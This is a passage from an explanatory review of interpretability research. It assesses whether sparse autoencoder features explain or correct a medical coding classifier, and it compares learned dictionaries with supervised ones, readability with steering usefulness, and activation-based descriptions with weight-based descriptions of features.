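The test therefore measures how well the classifier's associations agree with medicine. Even a faithful explanation would score poorly if the classifier's associations were strange. To test whether sparse features help people predict the classifier's output, researchers could show experts the active features and their weights for a new note, then ask which codes the classifier will assign. A second group could predict the codes from the highlighted words alone.

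### Finding errors and correcting them

Strange associations, such as DILA's link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer, are useful leads for finding faults. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which over 40% of the codes were never predicted correctly, so there are many faults to find.

However, an odd weight doesn't prove that it causes classification errors. The ovarian cancer feature may rarely be active in notes where athlete's foot is a plausible code, or its label may be wrong. Attention to a cancer-related token could also lower the code's score, as in the earlier "wound" example. A column full of sensible features doesn't guarantee that the code's predictions are right, either.

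The editing experiment shows that removing features that look unrelated to a code can do little to correct its predictions. For the code for injections of platelet inhibitors, Wu and colleagues found seven unrelated features among the 100 most relevant, including fractures of the shoulder blade, jaundice in newborns and a disease of the motor nerves. Setting the weights of the unrelated features to zero reduced false positives from 164 to 158 but increased false negatives from 66 to 68.

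Total errors fell from 230 to 226, a difference small enough that it might not hold on new notes. Raising the probability threshold for assigning the code would also reduce false positives and add false negatives, so the result doesn't show that the edit removed a particular mistake in the classifier's reasoning. The 158 remaining false positives must have other causes.

### What the reconstruction error leaves unexplained

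Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error for a frozen classifier's embedding. If the decision layer is linear, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_i f_i(w_c \cdot h_i) + w_c \cdot b_{dec} + b_c + w_c \cdot e$$

where $h_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The features account for the first term, the next two are constants, and the last is the effect of the reconstruction error.

Even when the reconstruction is close to the embedding, the reconstruction error can contribute much of the class score. Suppose the embedding is $(10, 1)$, the reconstruction is $(10, 0)$ and the class weights are $(0.1, 5)$. The reconstruction captures 99% of the embedding's squared length, but it contributes only 1 point to the score of $1 + 5 = 6$. A user who saw only the features would miss most of the reason for the prediction.

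For a linear decision layer, a tool could calculate $w_c \cdot e$ for every prediction and show it next to the features. For a more complicated classifier, it could compare the predictions from the original and reconstructed embeddings. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for AutoCodeDL across the whole test set. F1 was 0.262 with the original embeddings, 0.258 with the L1 reconstructions and 0.260 with the SPINE ones.

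The dictionaries therefore preserved nearly everything the classifier needed for its average performance. But the missing information could still have been decisive for some notes, because two classifiers with the same F1 can disagree about many individual notes.

### Learned dictionaries against supervised ones

A dictionary could score low because it is poor, or because no method could separate the concepts in that network. Comparing it with a method trained on labelled concepts helps to tell which. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for the language model Llama 2 7B. It used questions about cities, verbs and other entities in the same kind of editing test described earlier for frozen autoencoders, where an edit should change one attribute and leave the others alone.

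The sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts. An edit with no effect would score 50%, so the autoencoder had not separated the attributes well. A better separation was possible, since the best supervised method, which learned from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Huang and colleagues warn that a larger reconstruction error makes an autoencoder less faithful to the model under study.

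In the same year, Makelov and colleagues made a similar comparison in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Their supervised dictionary had a feature for each name in each role and for the order of the names. To calculate the feature for Mary as the recipient, they averaged the embeddings of all sentences in which she was the recipient and subtracted the overall average. Three features were enough to approximate an embedding.

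Subtracting one feature and adding another to change the recipient led GPT-2 to the intended prediction more than 80% of the time. Autoencoders trained on the same type of sentence gave less control, even with edits to up to six features. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and they did no better than task-specific dictionaries with random directions that stayed fixed during training.

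The readable features explained a good part of GPT-2's computation, even though they were poor tools for changing it. When Makelov and colleagues removed the features that didn't clearly match a name or position, the model often kept much of its ability to do the task. Removing the readable features instead greatly reduced that ability.

Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so the gap in control may not be permanent. Later that year, Makelov published a workshop paper titled *Sparse autoencoders match supervised features for model steering on the IOI task*. The IOI task involves the same kind of sentence.

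### Are more readable dictionaries more useful?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared how readable features are with how useful they are for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the embeddings to change what a language model writes. They trained 90 autoencoders of five types on three language models, at six levels of sparsity. To measure readability, they had a language model score how well descriptions of the features predicted their activity. Another language model judged whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

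The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. This means if we pick two dictionaries at random, the more readable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among dictionaries with an L0 of about 50, but slightly negative at about 520 and 820. Each of these groups had only 15 dictionaries, so the differences between them are uncertain.

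Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. Readability did not predict how much a dictionary gained from the selection (correlation −0.069, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.07).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between readability and usefulness widens for the most effective features. But they measured the gain as a percentage of each dictionary's original score, and a dictionary that starts low has more room for a large percentage gain. More readable dictionaries tended to start higher, so their gains could be smaller even if their selected features were better. They also compared whole dictionaries, so their results can't show whether the readable features within one dictionary are the useful ones.

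A feature that steers poorly may still explain a prediction well, because steering adds a concept that the input may not contain, while an explanation concerns the effect of a concept already there. For a classifier, it is more relevant to test whether readable features have larger or more predictable effects on the class scores.

### When a feature is active and what it does

Most feature descriptions are based on inputs that activate the feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that such a description can be accurate and still leave out how the feature affects the model. They examine the weights instead. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the language model's output weights shows which next words the feature makes more likely. Multiplying it by the next layer's attention weights shows how the feature affects which tokens that layer attends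 to.

On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 raised the scores of a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". This share depends heavily on the cutoffs, because Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each of their three criteria so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass. Such features were more common in the early and late layers than in the middle, and this pattern is more robust than the overall share.

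Liu and Deng confirmed that these features affect the expected words by ablating them in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a feature changed the score of the word most closely associated with it by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison features of similar size that were active at the same position, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13.

Other features had strong effects on attention. Judging by the weights, some of them direct a token's attention to a few targets. In every test, removing one of these features changed that attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For features that attract attention to a token, the median ratio was between 9 and 37. Liu and Deng ran these tests on the inputs that activate each feature most, so the effects may be weaker on typical inputs.

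Explaining a classifier requires describing both which inputs activate a feature and how that feature affects the output. If the decision layer is linear, a tool could show each feature's effect on a class score per unit of activation, $w_c \cdot h_i$, next to the feature's description without further tests.
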